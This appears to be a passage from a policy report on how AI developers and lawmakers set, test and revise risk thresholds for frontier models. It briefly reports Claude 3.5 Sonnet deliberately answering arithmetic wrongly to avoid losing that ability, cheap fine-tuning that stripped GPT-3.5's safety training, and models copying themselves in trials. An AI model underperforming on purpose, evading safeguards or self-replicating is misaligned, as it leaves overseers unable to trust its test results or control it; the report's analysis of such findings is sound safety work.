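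Other developers chose different multiples. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of further training. Estimates in Anthropic's policy can be used to convert these multiples into time. Anthropic put the growth in training computation at 4.2 times a year and the gain from better algorithms at 2.8 times, which together make about 11.8 times a year.

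| Policy | Increase in effective compute | Time to reach it at 11.8 times a year | Calendar trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 2 times | 3.4 months | none |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | 6.7 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic, 2024 and 2025 | 4 times | 6.7 months | 6 months |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | 8.7 months | 3 months |

At that rate, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind would usually have reached the time trigger before the compute trigger. The compute trigger mattered mainly as protection against an unusually large training run.

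Anthropic's testing policy offered less protection against a new training method. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from text, but developers produce reasoning models mostly through further training after that stage. The two largest steps on the Epoch Capabilities Index, to OpenAI's o1-preview and o1, came within three months of each other, so testing every six months could have missed both. Only the discretion to order extra tests would have addressed this problem.

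Both companies have since replaced the multiples with qualitative criteria. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said it would test its most powerful models regularly, along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in capability over previous ones. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, rather than with each release. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already publicly analysed.

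The second part of that rule lets comparisons form a chain, because a short analysis in one model's release document is enough to make that model a reference for the next. Anthropic also decides what counts as significant. The regular Risk Report limits this problem because it has to cover the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, whatever the previous report found. The weakness is therefore mostly delay, since a large total change can go without that broader analysis for months, but not years.

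### Similar and modified models in the European Union

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI face fewer requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote its safety and security chapter (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025). Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test their most capable models, but they can claim an exemption for a model that is similarly safe to one already shown to comply (encyclopedia entry, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They also don't have to publish summaries of their safety documents for such a model (*Overview of the Code of Practice*).

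The code makes it hard to clear a series of models by comparing each with the one before it. The new model may score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and the developer must know of no other difference likely to increase the risk. A steadily improving series of frontier models would soon fail that test. The reference model must also have completed the code's full assessment, or have been on the market before the chapter appeared in July 2025. A model that passed by similarity has not completed the full assessment, so it should not be able to serve as the reference for another.

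The exception for older models resembles the one for devices sold before 1976. It lets a model become a reference without having gone through the code's assessment, but only if the developer knows the model well and has no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The exception should matter less each year, since models from before July 2025 are no longer near the frontier and few new frontier models can score as low as they do.

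A separate EU rule covers companies that modify someone else's model. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, such a company takes on a provider's legal duties for its modification if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as training the original did. This threshold exempts thousands of small businesses that adapt a model to, say, legal documents or customer service.

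But a series of modifications can pass this test too. If ten companies in turn each add 30% of the original computation, the last model will have used four times as much computation as the original, though no company has exceeded the threshold. If each company may instead measure its 30% against the model it received, the total can reach nearly 14 times the original. This loophole should be closed, but it isn't evidence of harm, because such long series are uncommon today.

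The more serious problem is that the amount of added computation is a poor measure of some dangerous changes. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed much of the safety training from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. A threshold set as a fraction of the original computation could not catch that change without also covering the small businesses. A rule about modified models needs to cover changed safeguards separately from added computation.

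### The case for counting only marginal risk

Some assessments compare a model with everything people can already use, including search engines, textbooks and other companies' models. Marginal risk is the risk that the model adds to what these resources already make possible.

In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued for this measure in a paper on open models, which anyone can download. They said a critic should identify a specific threat, establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work, and then show how much risk the model adds. Someone who asks a model how to make a poison gains little if a search engine would give the same answer. They reviewed research on misuse, from phishing to biological weapons, and found it insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

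This approach stops people from blaming AI for dangers that existed before it. It also directs attention to what holds an attacker back. If the hard part of a biological attack is laboratory work, a model that only recites published facts deserves less concern than one that can troubleshoot a failed experiment.

The reply is that small increases in risk add up. If "what people can already use" includes last month's models, each release raises the baseline for the next. If each model increases the risk by 10%, the first nineteen make it about six times as large, but the twentieth is still counted as adding only 10%.

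Competition creates a second difficulty, even without a series of releases. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and the yearly chance of a disastrous attack is 1% if none of the models is available and 5% if at least one is. Withdrawing any one model would not change the risk, so each company can correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though the five models together add four percentage points. This differs from Derek Parfit's example of the torturers, in which each torturer adds a little pain.

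Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A company deciding alone whether to withhold a model needs to know what withholding it would achieve, which may be very little. A government that can bind all five companies needs to know how much risk they create together. It can't work this out by adding up the companies' individual reports, because each company could truthfully report that its own model adds no risk even when the five together create some.

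A fixed baseline avoids this accumulation. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic measured how much a model would help someone make biological or chemical weapons against the online resources available in 2023. It said it wanted to know how much risk the current generations of models were creating. It conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. Testers in 2026, for example, can't easily be limited to the internet of 2023. Anthropic's 2026 policy keeps 2023 as an example of a baseline for novel weapons.

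### When a competitor goes first

Another footnote in the same 2025 policy used a moving baseline. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. It reasoned that it would then add only a little to the risk. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

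OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, with tighter conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, it must confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the competitor's.

These clauses address a real problem, since a careful company that stops while careless ones continue may lose customers, staff and influence and prevent little harm. But when several companies have such clauses, they may lower their standards towards those of the least careful developer, and having to stay slightly more protective than that developer is a weak limit. Each company can also truthfully say that it added little to the danger, as in the example of the five companies.

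Anthropic went further in 2026 and no longer promises to follow its full recommendations for the industry if other developers don't. If it has a clear lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it loses that lead or can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. The policy contains no firm commitment to delay when Anthropic has no clear lead and a relevant competitor lacks such measures, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too.

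In return, Anthropic must show more of its reasoning. If the risk from the whole industry is high and the company relies on the argument that its own share is small, its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and set out the benefits of continuing. When this argument is a major factor in the decision, the report needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy. These requirements make it harder for the company to quietly use marginal risk as an excuse, but they don't limit the total risk.

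Like other exceptions to safety rules, lowered safeguards need an end date. A rule could require the company to restore them after, say, three months unless it shows that the rival's model is still available and poorly protected.

### Keeping track of the total

Comparing models can still save reviewers nearly as much work if the reference model does not change with each release. Anthropic chose Claude Opus 4.5 as such a reference in November 2025, when it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded it. Anthropic published the first of these reports, on Opus 4.6, the following February. Opus 4.5 remained the reference, so a model only slightly better than Opus 4.6 would still need a report.

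They can also limit the total change since the last full assessment. If the limit is a 50% increase in risk and each release raises risk by 10%, the first four releases stay under the limit, but the fifth brings the total increase to 61% and needs a full assessment. Nobody can measure risk that precisely, so in practice the limit would apply to something that testers can score. For example, a limit of five ECI points would require a full assessment about every four months at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The step of 5.9 points to o1-preview would have required one immediately. The same limit can therefore trigger an assessment after one big step or several small ones, though each dangerous ability needs its own limit.

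The limit fails if the full assessment only compares the model with the last one assessed. If reviewers pass a model because it is "only five points above the last one we assessed", the increases can still add up from one full assessment to the next. In a full assessment, reviewers need to judge whether the model's level of risk is acceptable, however small the increase.

Reviews on fixed dates cover changes that reviews at each release miss, such as better tools for an old model or new models that a company uses only internally. But reviewing only on fixed dates is too slow. At 14 ECI points a year, models gain seven points in six months, more than the step to o1-preview. Outside review adds further delay. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report covered the models the company had on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared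 on 5 November, 113 days later and six weeks after the release of Claude Opus 5.5. METR agreed that the models in the report posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Requiring a full assessment at a fixed date or once the cumulative limit is reached, whichever comes first, avoids both gaps. The assessment can also happen earlier, since waiting until release is too late if staff have already been using the model for months. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for laws requiring companies to assess certain risks before they start training a new frontier model or use it internally.

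A developer that passes a model by comparing it with an earlier one can record which earlier model it used and which tests that model took. If the earlier model turns out to be more dangerous than the developer thought, the developer can then find and re-examine every model that passed by comparison with it. Ardaugh and colleagues had to reconstruct the hip implant's ancestry after the recall.

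## Drawing a line on a continuous scale

In a full assessment, reviewers judge whether a model's level of risk is acceptable, so someone must first set a limit on acceptable risk. No capability scale shows where that limit should be. Lawmakers have faced the same problem with age, speed and alcohol, and have usually chosen a number and enforced it.

### Why an arbitrary line can be reasonable

In 1970, Britain lowered the legal age of adulthood from 21 to 18. Nobody matures overnight at 18, and some 17-year-olds have better judgement than some 40-year-olds. Officials could assess each person's maturity instead, but that would be slow and would give them a great deal of power. For decades, registrars in the American South abused such power by marking literacy tests as they pleased to keep Black citizens from voting. Age is a crude measure of maturity, but anyone can check it on a birth certificate.

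The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defended such lines in a dissent of 1928. He wrote that a line seems arbitrary when looked at by itself, because it might nearly as well lie a little to one side. But there has to be a line, and no logic can fix it exactly, so a court should accept the legislature's choice unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". On this view, someone who objects to a threshold has to show that it lies outside the defensible range, not just that a neighbouring value would have done as well.

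When several parties must settle on the same line, some arbitrary choices work better than others. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to choose heads or tails, telling them they would win only if a partner chose the same side. Of 42 people, 36 chose heads. When he asked where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with no place arranged, most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such choices focal points, because they stand out enough that each person expects the other to pick them. He later used the idea to explain limits in war. Enemies can keep to "no poison gas" without negotiating, whereas "only a little gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom.

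The thresholds for training computation in AI laws are focal points too. A limit of 10²⁶ operations is no better than one of 1.2 × 10²⁶, but a power of ten is easy to agree on, and a company that wants a slightly higher limit has to explain why it should not be higher still. President Biden used 10²⁶ in an October 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, but California and New York later chose the same number. People can easily agree on a focal point and keep to it, but this is not evidence that it is in the right place.

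### Precise rules and vague standards

Lawyers call a precise limit, such as 65 miles an hour, a rule, and a vague one, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a standard. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that the two differ mainly in when someone works out the details. Lawmakers do it in advance for a rule, while a court does it afterwards for a standard. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to apply, so it is worthwhile when the same situation comes up thousands of times.

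A speed limit of 65 mph penalises a careful driver doing 70 on an empty road and allows a reckless one to do 64 in fog. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, can in principle get both cases right, but drivers can't be sure beforehand what it permits. From December 1995, Montana had no numerical daytime limit for cars and required only a "reasonable and prudent" speed. A policeman ticketed Rudy Stanko for doing 85, but gave no opinion on what speed would have been reasonable. In 1998 the state's supreme court found the requirement too vague to enforce, and the next year the legislature set a limit of 75.

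AI policies use both rules and standards. "More than 10²⁶ operations" is a rule, whereas "significantly help" someone make a weapon is a standard. Kaplow's reasoning seems to favour standards here, since frontier models are few and differ a lot. But the company that wants to release the model usually interprets the standard itself, and a court's ruling after a catastrophe would come too late.

Road law avoids some of these problems by combining rules and standards. A driver who keeps to the speed limit in fog may still be guilty of careless driving. An AI policy can likewise use a rule to decide which models need examination and a standard to judge what the examiners find.

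### Compute, capability, risk and harm

Lawmakers have listed some criteria for a good line, though no quantity does well on all of them. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a state department to review the law's definitions every year and to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. The preamble to the EU's AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) adds that thresholds should strongly predict a model's capabilities and the associated risk.

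| Quantity | What it measures | When it warns | How a developer can game it | Who can verify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The number of operations in training | Before training starts | Getting more ability from methods that the count leaves out | Chip and cloud suppliers, auditors |
| Measured capability | Performance on chosen tasks | Once there is a model to test | Testing with weak tools or too little effort | Testers with full access to the model |
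| Estimated risk | How likely and how bad the harm would be | Before release, if the estimate is sound | Choosing favourable assumptions | Experts can check the reasoning but hardly the number |
| Observed harm | Deaths, injuries and losses | After the damage | Disputing the cause or failing to report | Police, hospitals, insurers, courts |

For a typical language model, a developer can estimate training compute as

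C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training text. The developer chooses both before it starts, so it knows early whether it will cross a line. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stays just under a limit of 10²⁵. With 17 trillion tokens it would go over. Whoever rents out the chips can roughly check the total from their number and running time.

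Capability tests measure something closer to what people worry about, but a low score may only mean that the testers did a poor job or that the model performed below its ability. In 2024 Apollo Research, a London group that tests for deceptive behaviour, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a document stating that if it scored high in arithmetic, that ability would be removed. The model then gave wrong answers to problems it could otherwise solve.

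A decision-maker would most like to know the estimated risk, because it takes safeguards and likely attackers into account. Aircraft designers must keep the probability of a failure that would destroy the plane below about one in a billion per flight hour, and they can estimate that probability from decades of data on parts. An AI developer has to multiply guesses, such as how many people would attempt an attack, how often the model would help them, and how often they would then succeed. If each of these guesses could be ten times too high or too low, the product could be a thousand times too high or too low. A developer that halved all three would report an eighth of the risk, and no outsider could prove the estimate wrong. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung therefore recommended that companies use an acceptable level of risk to help choose their capability thresholds,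 then base decisions mainly on those thresholds.

Harm is the easiest marker to recognise, but it comes last. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. Most of the incidents on its list involve harm that has already happened. The theft of a model's files, for instance, counts only if it results in death or injury. However, the state could hear before anyone is hurt if a model deceives its developer to get round controls and so materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Such deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to bring it out.

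Reports of harm also help correct the other lines. If a model that scored far below a capability threshold helps cause a serious attack, either the threshold was too high or the test missed something.

### The lines in European and American law

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. According to a recital of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman), the provider must also notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will.

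A provider may contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when the presumption does not cover it.

California and New York set the threshold ten times higher and impose the heaviest duties only on large companies. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows California's definitions almost word for word.

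| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | None | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Applies from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Crossing any of these lines does not by itself stop a release. In the two states, every developer above the line must publish basic facts about a new frontier model, and large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Both states count the computation a developer adds to an earlier model, so a developer can't stay under the line by splitting one long training run into several short ones.

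New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes how the 2026 amendment replaced a definition of large developers based on computation with California's revenue test. Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts, but it doesn't measure danger. A start-up with billions from investors and no revenue could train one of the most capable models in the world and face only the lighter duties.

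Both states define catastrophic risk by the harm that could follow from a single incident, which must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage. They also avoid the moving baseline that makes marginal risk hard to assess. A developer may disregard information only if people can already get it in much the same form from a source "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). It therefore can't excuse its own model on the grounds that a competitor's model already provides the same information.

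Lawmakers intend the compute thresholds to change over time. The European Commission explained in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the 10²⁵ threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which then cost tens of millions of euros to train, and that it might update the figure so that it continued to single them out. California's yearly review has the same aim. This suits a law about leading companies, but if the threshold rises as the frontier advances, a model that once needed extra care can fall outside the law without having become any safer. The California legislature acknowledged in its findings that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

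### Has compute come apart from capability?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are a poor basis for regulation because the relation between computation and risk is uncertain and changes fast. Small models keep overtaking larger ones. For example, the V3 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the formula above. That is a third of the EU threshold and about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a less capable model. Reasoning models weaken the link further because they can also improve their answers by using more computation after training, which the thresholds don't count.

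Better algorithms also raise the ability a model can reach with a fixed amount of training computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that they make training about 2.8 times more efficient each year. At that rate, 10²⁵ operations produce as much ability today as 22 times that number did three years ago. The EU would have to lower its line from 10²⁵ to about 5 × 10²³ over three years to keep covering models of the same ability. Training runs are also growing, and by June 2025 Epoch AI had counted more than thirty models above 10²⁵. A fixed line can therefore cover more models than regulators expected while missing more of the capable models trained with less computation.

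The EU's rule for amending the threshold does not resolve this tension. The Commission may consider "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", but these can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold if it is meant to catch dangerous models. More efficient hardware lets more companies afford a large training run, which is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to single out the few leaders.

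Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler answered the general objection in 2024 by arguing that regulators should use compute only as a first filter. Compute is easy to measure and available before training, so regulators can use it to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, then use capability tests to decide which safeguards those models need. This approach handles false alarms well, because a provider can show that a flagged model is harmless, but it is weaker on misses, because the Commission can designate a model below the line only if somebody notices it first. Regulators could reduce the misses by requiring a short capability test for general-purpose models above, say, a hundredth of the compute line, and a full examination of any that score near the frontier.

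### From a threat to a test

Company thresholds start from a threat, and biological weapons are the most developed example. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic first had to map who might cause harm, how they might do it, and what holds them back. One such person has an undergraduate science degree and wants to kill many people. There are far more graduates than weapons experts, so a model that gave graduates the experts' abilities would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to offset this.

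The next step is to find the abilities that matter. An attack has several stages, and failure at any one stops it. Suppose there are four, and a novice has a 30% chance of getting through each. He completes all four less than 1% of the time. If a model raises his chance at each stage to 60%, he succeeds 13% of the time, or 16 times as often. A test of one stage would show only a doubling. But if novices nearly always fail at one stage and the model can't help there, its help with the rest hardly matters, so testers need to know where people now fail.

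The company then has to state how much help is too much, and for whom. The three largest American developers describe their lowest or only biological threshold as follows.

| Developer and version | Who gets the help | What crosses the line |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
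| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, to create known biological or chemical threats |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | People or groups with low to medium resources | Enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale |

All of these are standards, because "significant", "meaningful" and "severe" don't specify an amount. OpenAI's version has the advantage of a dated baseline. Google DeepMind's refers to expected harm, which makes it partly a risk threshold and harder to test.

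Anthropic and OpenAI each also have a higher threshold. A model crosses Anthropic's if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, to develop a new weapon from design to release. A model crosses OpenAI's if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process without human intervention.

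Testers can't watch novices build real weapons, so they use questions and harmless substitute tasks. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025, has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists scored 22% on questions within their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. Answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work, so a high score does not show that a novice with the model could carry out an attack. A very low score is better evidence that the model would give a novice little help.

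Finally, the testers need a safety margin so that they raise the alarm before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose they judge that a model scoring 60% would be at the threshold. If models gain three points a month and the next test is four months away, the testers should subtract 12 points. They might subtract another 10 because attackers may find better ways to use the model than the testers did, and 5 for chance variation in the score. They should then raise the alarm at 33%.

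Anthropic's original 2023 policy set the margin at a factor of six in effective compute. Because the company tested at every fourfold increase, this left a factor of 1.5 for mistakes. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how big the margin should be. It also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones kept changing, and instead required an argument that the model was far enough below the threshold.

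These are fair reasons, but the change replaced a rule with a standard that the company applies to itself. Anthropic could regain much of the lost precision by writing down the test, the alarm level and the reasons for the margin before each round, even if it changes them for the next one.

### Red lines that name outcomes

Scientists and politicians have also proposed red lines that would bind every developer. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself. It also should not be able to keep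 misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could do any of these things.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual high-level meetings. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with robust enforcement. The call leaves the choice of lines to governments, though its organisers suggest examples, such as not letting AI command nuclear weapons.

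The main criticism of such lists is that they name outcomes without a test for whether a system has crossed the line. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, and declared that AI had passed the red line on self-replication. But the researchers had equipped the models to operate a computer and told them to make the copies. There was no settled definition for deciding whether this counted as copying without human approval and assistance. The announcement had little effect on how developers released their models.

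The criticism shows that these lists are unfinished, but people can agree on an outcome before they agree on how to detect it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas in war without providing a way to check compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention added lists of chemicals and international inspections 68 years later, in 1993. In the meantime, a simple prohibition can also serve as a focal point, as "no gas" did in Schelling's account. But AI is changing too fast for governments to take that long over the tests. At their Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the scientists of the International Dialogues called for verifiable red lines that consider both what a system can do and how inclined it is to do it. For the line on weapons, governments could start from the companies' definitions, which at least specify who gets the help and sometimes what to compare it with.

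### Changing a line without letting it drift

Thresholds need revising as they go out of date, but a developer that can revise them at will may raise one whenever a model comes near it. The minimum protection against this is to date each version and state the reasons for any change. Anthropic numbers each version of its policy, publishes it by the day it takes effect and logs what changed. Its board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. California's law requires any large frontier developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the New York State Legislature has adopted the same requirement.

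A developer's reasons for moving a line help only if outsiders can judge them. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating an early level of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running, as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company explained that it had chosen the trigger while still working out what the threat was, and that it now believed the level it had first considered didn't require stricter safeguards. Critics can dispute that reasoning because Anthropic stated how its view had changed.

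A later change is harder to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic set its higher biological threshold at a model that could significantly help groups such as a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May it changed the threshold to a model that could stand in for scarce world-leading specialists, and changed the weapons to those with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The only reason Anthropic gives in its log is that the new wording better tracks the threat of concern.

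The revision raised the amount of help a model must give and lowered the amount of harm that must be possible. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team's work but can't replace the specialist it lacks might have met the old description but not the new one. A model that can replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19, might have met the new description but not the old one, so nobody can tell from the wording alone whether the threshold became stricter.

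To check whether the new wording has loosened the threshold, the company could judge its last five models under both versions and publish the results side by side. If every model stays on the same side of the line, the revision may only have clarified the wording. If several models that were over the line are now under it and none has moved the other way, the company has loosened the threshold, whatever its reasons. The check takes little work if testers have kept the old answers. A model already in testing when the wording changes should have to pass under both versions, because that is the model the company has most reason to want to release.

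Fixed dates for revision also make it harder to change a line to suit a particular model. California's Department of Technology must make recommendations every year from January 2027, and the New York office that administers the RAISE Act must report annually from 2028 and include any changes it recommends. The legislature in each state then decides whether to move the line, so the developers bound by it don't have the final say.

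## Deciding when tests cannot show whether the line is crossed

Even when a developer words a capability threshold carefully and leaves it unchanged, it can have a model that nobody can show to be above or below it. A rule-out is a finding that a model is clearly below a threshold. Early models were easy to rule out because they failed nearly every test. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have released several models that they could neither rule out nor show to have crossed a threshold, so they had to choose safeguards despite that uncertainty.

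### Why some models stay in between

Tests of how much a model would help someone make a weapon rely on questions and substitute tasks. They can therefore rule out the danger when a model does badly, but they leave the question mostly open when it does well. This means an easy test stops being useful once every new model does well on it.

Results also depend on how hard the testers try. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low, but such techniques can change results a lot. A model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts will solve it at least once in ten attempts 89% of the time. The 89% figure applies only if an attacker can recognise a correct answer; otherwise the relevant figure is 20%.

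Tests in which people do real laboratory work come closer than quicker tests to showing whether the line is crossed. But they take months, and the developer has usually released a better model by the time the tests finish.

### Who has to prove what

A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold has two simple options. It can add safeguards only if tests show that the model has crossed it, or add them unless tests show that it hasn't.

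Suppose the threshold corresponds to a score of 60% on some test, and the score may be wrong by up to 10 points either way. A developer that requires proof that a model has crossed the threshold would start safeguards at 70%, while one that requires proof that it hasn't would start them at 50%. If models gain three points a month, the stricter rule would apply safeguards to releases nearly seven months earlier.

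Anthropic chose the second rule in its 2025 policy. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. Anthropic warned in a footnote that this could last for a "substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold.

The choice also affects a developer's incentive to test well. If a developer must add safeguards only after tests prove danger, it can avoid them by testing poorly. Under Anthropic's rule, an inconclusive test leads to safeguards, so the company gains from better evidence when a model is harmless. It could still gain from a weak test that produced a low score, because the score would seem to show that the model lacked the dangerous capability. The policy guarded against this by requiring testers to use the tools a realistic attacker would have and to explain their results.

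### A decision with numbers

Suppose safeguards for a model cost 1, in any unit, and releasing it without them would do harm worth 20 if it has crossed the threshold and none if it hasn't. If the chance that it has crossed is p, the expected harm without safeguards is 20p. Safeguards are worth their cost when 20p is more than 1, which means when p is more than 5%. In general, for safeguards that cost c and harm of H, the developer should add them when

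p > c / H

If testers put the chance that the model has crossed the threshold at 15%, the expected harm is 3, so the developer should pay for safeguards even though the model is probably below the threshold. The developer doesn't need a precise estimate, since the answer is the same at 10% and at 40%. A developer that waited until it was 95% sure that the model had crossed would be acting as if the harm were only about 5% greater than the cost of the safeguards.

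The calculation assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm. If they prevent half, the break-even chance rises to 10%. The same happens if they work perfectly but half the harm would occur anyway because a competitor offers an equally capable model without them.

It also leaves out the fact that the developer pays for the safeguards while most of the harm falls on other people. If an attack would cost the developer only 2 in lawsuits and lost customers, and it counted only its own losses, it would wait until the chance reached 50%.

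Another omission is the option of testing further. If the chance of crossing the line is 15%, a perfect test would spare the developer the cost of safeguards 85% of the time, so the test would be worth up to 85% of that cost. The developer can keep the safeguards on during testing, since it can remove them later but can't undo an attack.

The result depends most on the cost of the safeguards. If they cost 15 instead of 1, perhaps because the company would have to stop training for a year, the break-even chance is 75%. The company would then need fairly strong evidence of danger to justify the safeguards, and its tests may not provide it.

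### Claude Opus 4 and the first precautionary safeguards

Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Until May 2025, it released all its models under ASL-2. The next level, ASL-3, is meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop criminals and most other attackers from stealing the model.

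Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the relevant threshold to stay at ASL-2. But it had improved on some of the substitute tasks, and Anthropic decided to have ASL-3 safeguards ready for its next top model whether or not tests showed a need for them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the safeguards in place before they became necessary and expected to need practice with them.

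Claude Opus 4 came out that May. It did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic applied ASL-3 because it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, even though the results did not prove that it had. Claude Sonnet 4, announced at the same time, had improved less, and Anthropic judged that it did not approach the threshold.

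The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, which are separate language models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of material on biological weapons. They sometimes block legitimate questions, so Anthropic exempted some organisations it had vetted. Anthropic described the extra computing they need as moderate but gave no figure. It also used more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave its computers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy out a model's very large files.

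Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed ASL-3's security requirements to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that mass misuse would more likely come from people tricking the model than from theft, and that the few employees able to steal it hardly changed the risk. That may be right, but a company that can redefine its safeguards shortly before it needs them has some control over how demanding they are.

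Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced that the company would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if the model was below the threshold. The company had noticed that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. In February 2026 it committed to maintaining or improving ASL-3 for models that cross the threshold. Releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 also raised the same question about the next level, because Anthropic had to rule out that the model needed ASL-4, whose safeguards it had barely defined.

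### OpenAI's precautionary ratings

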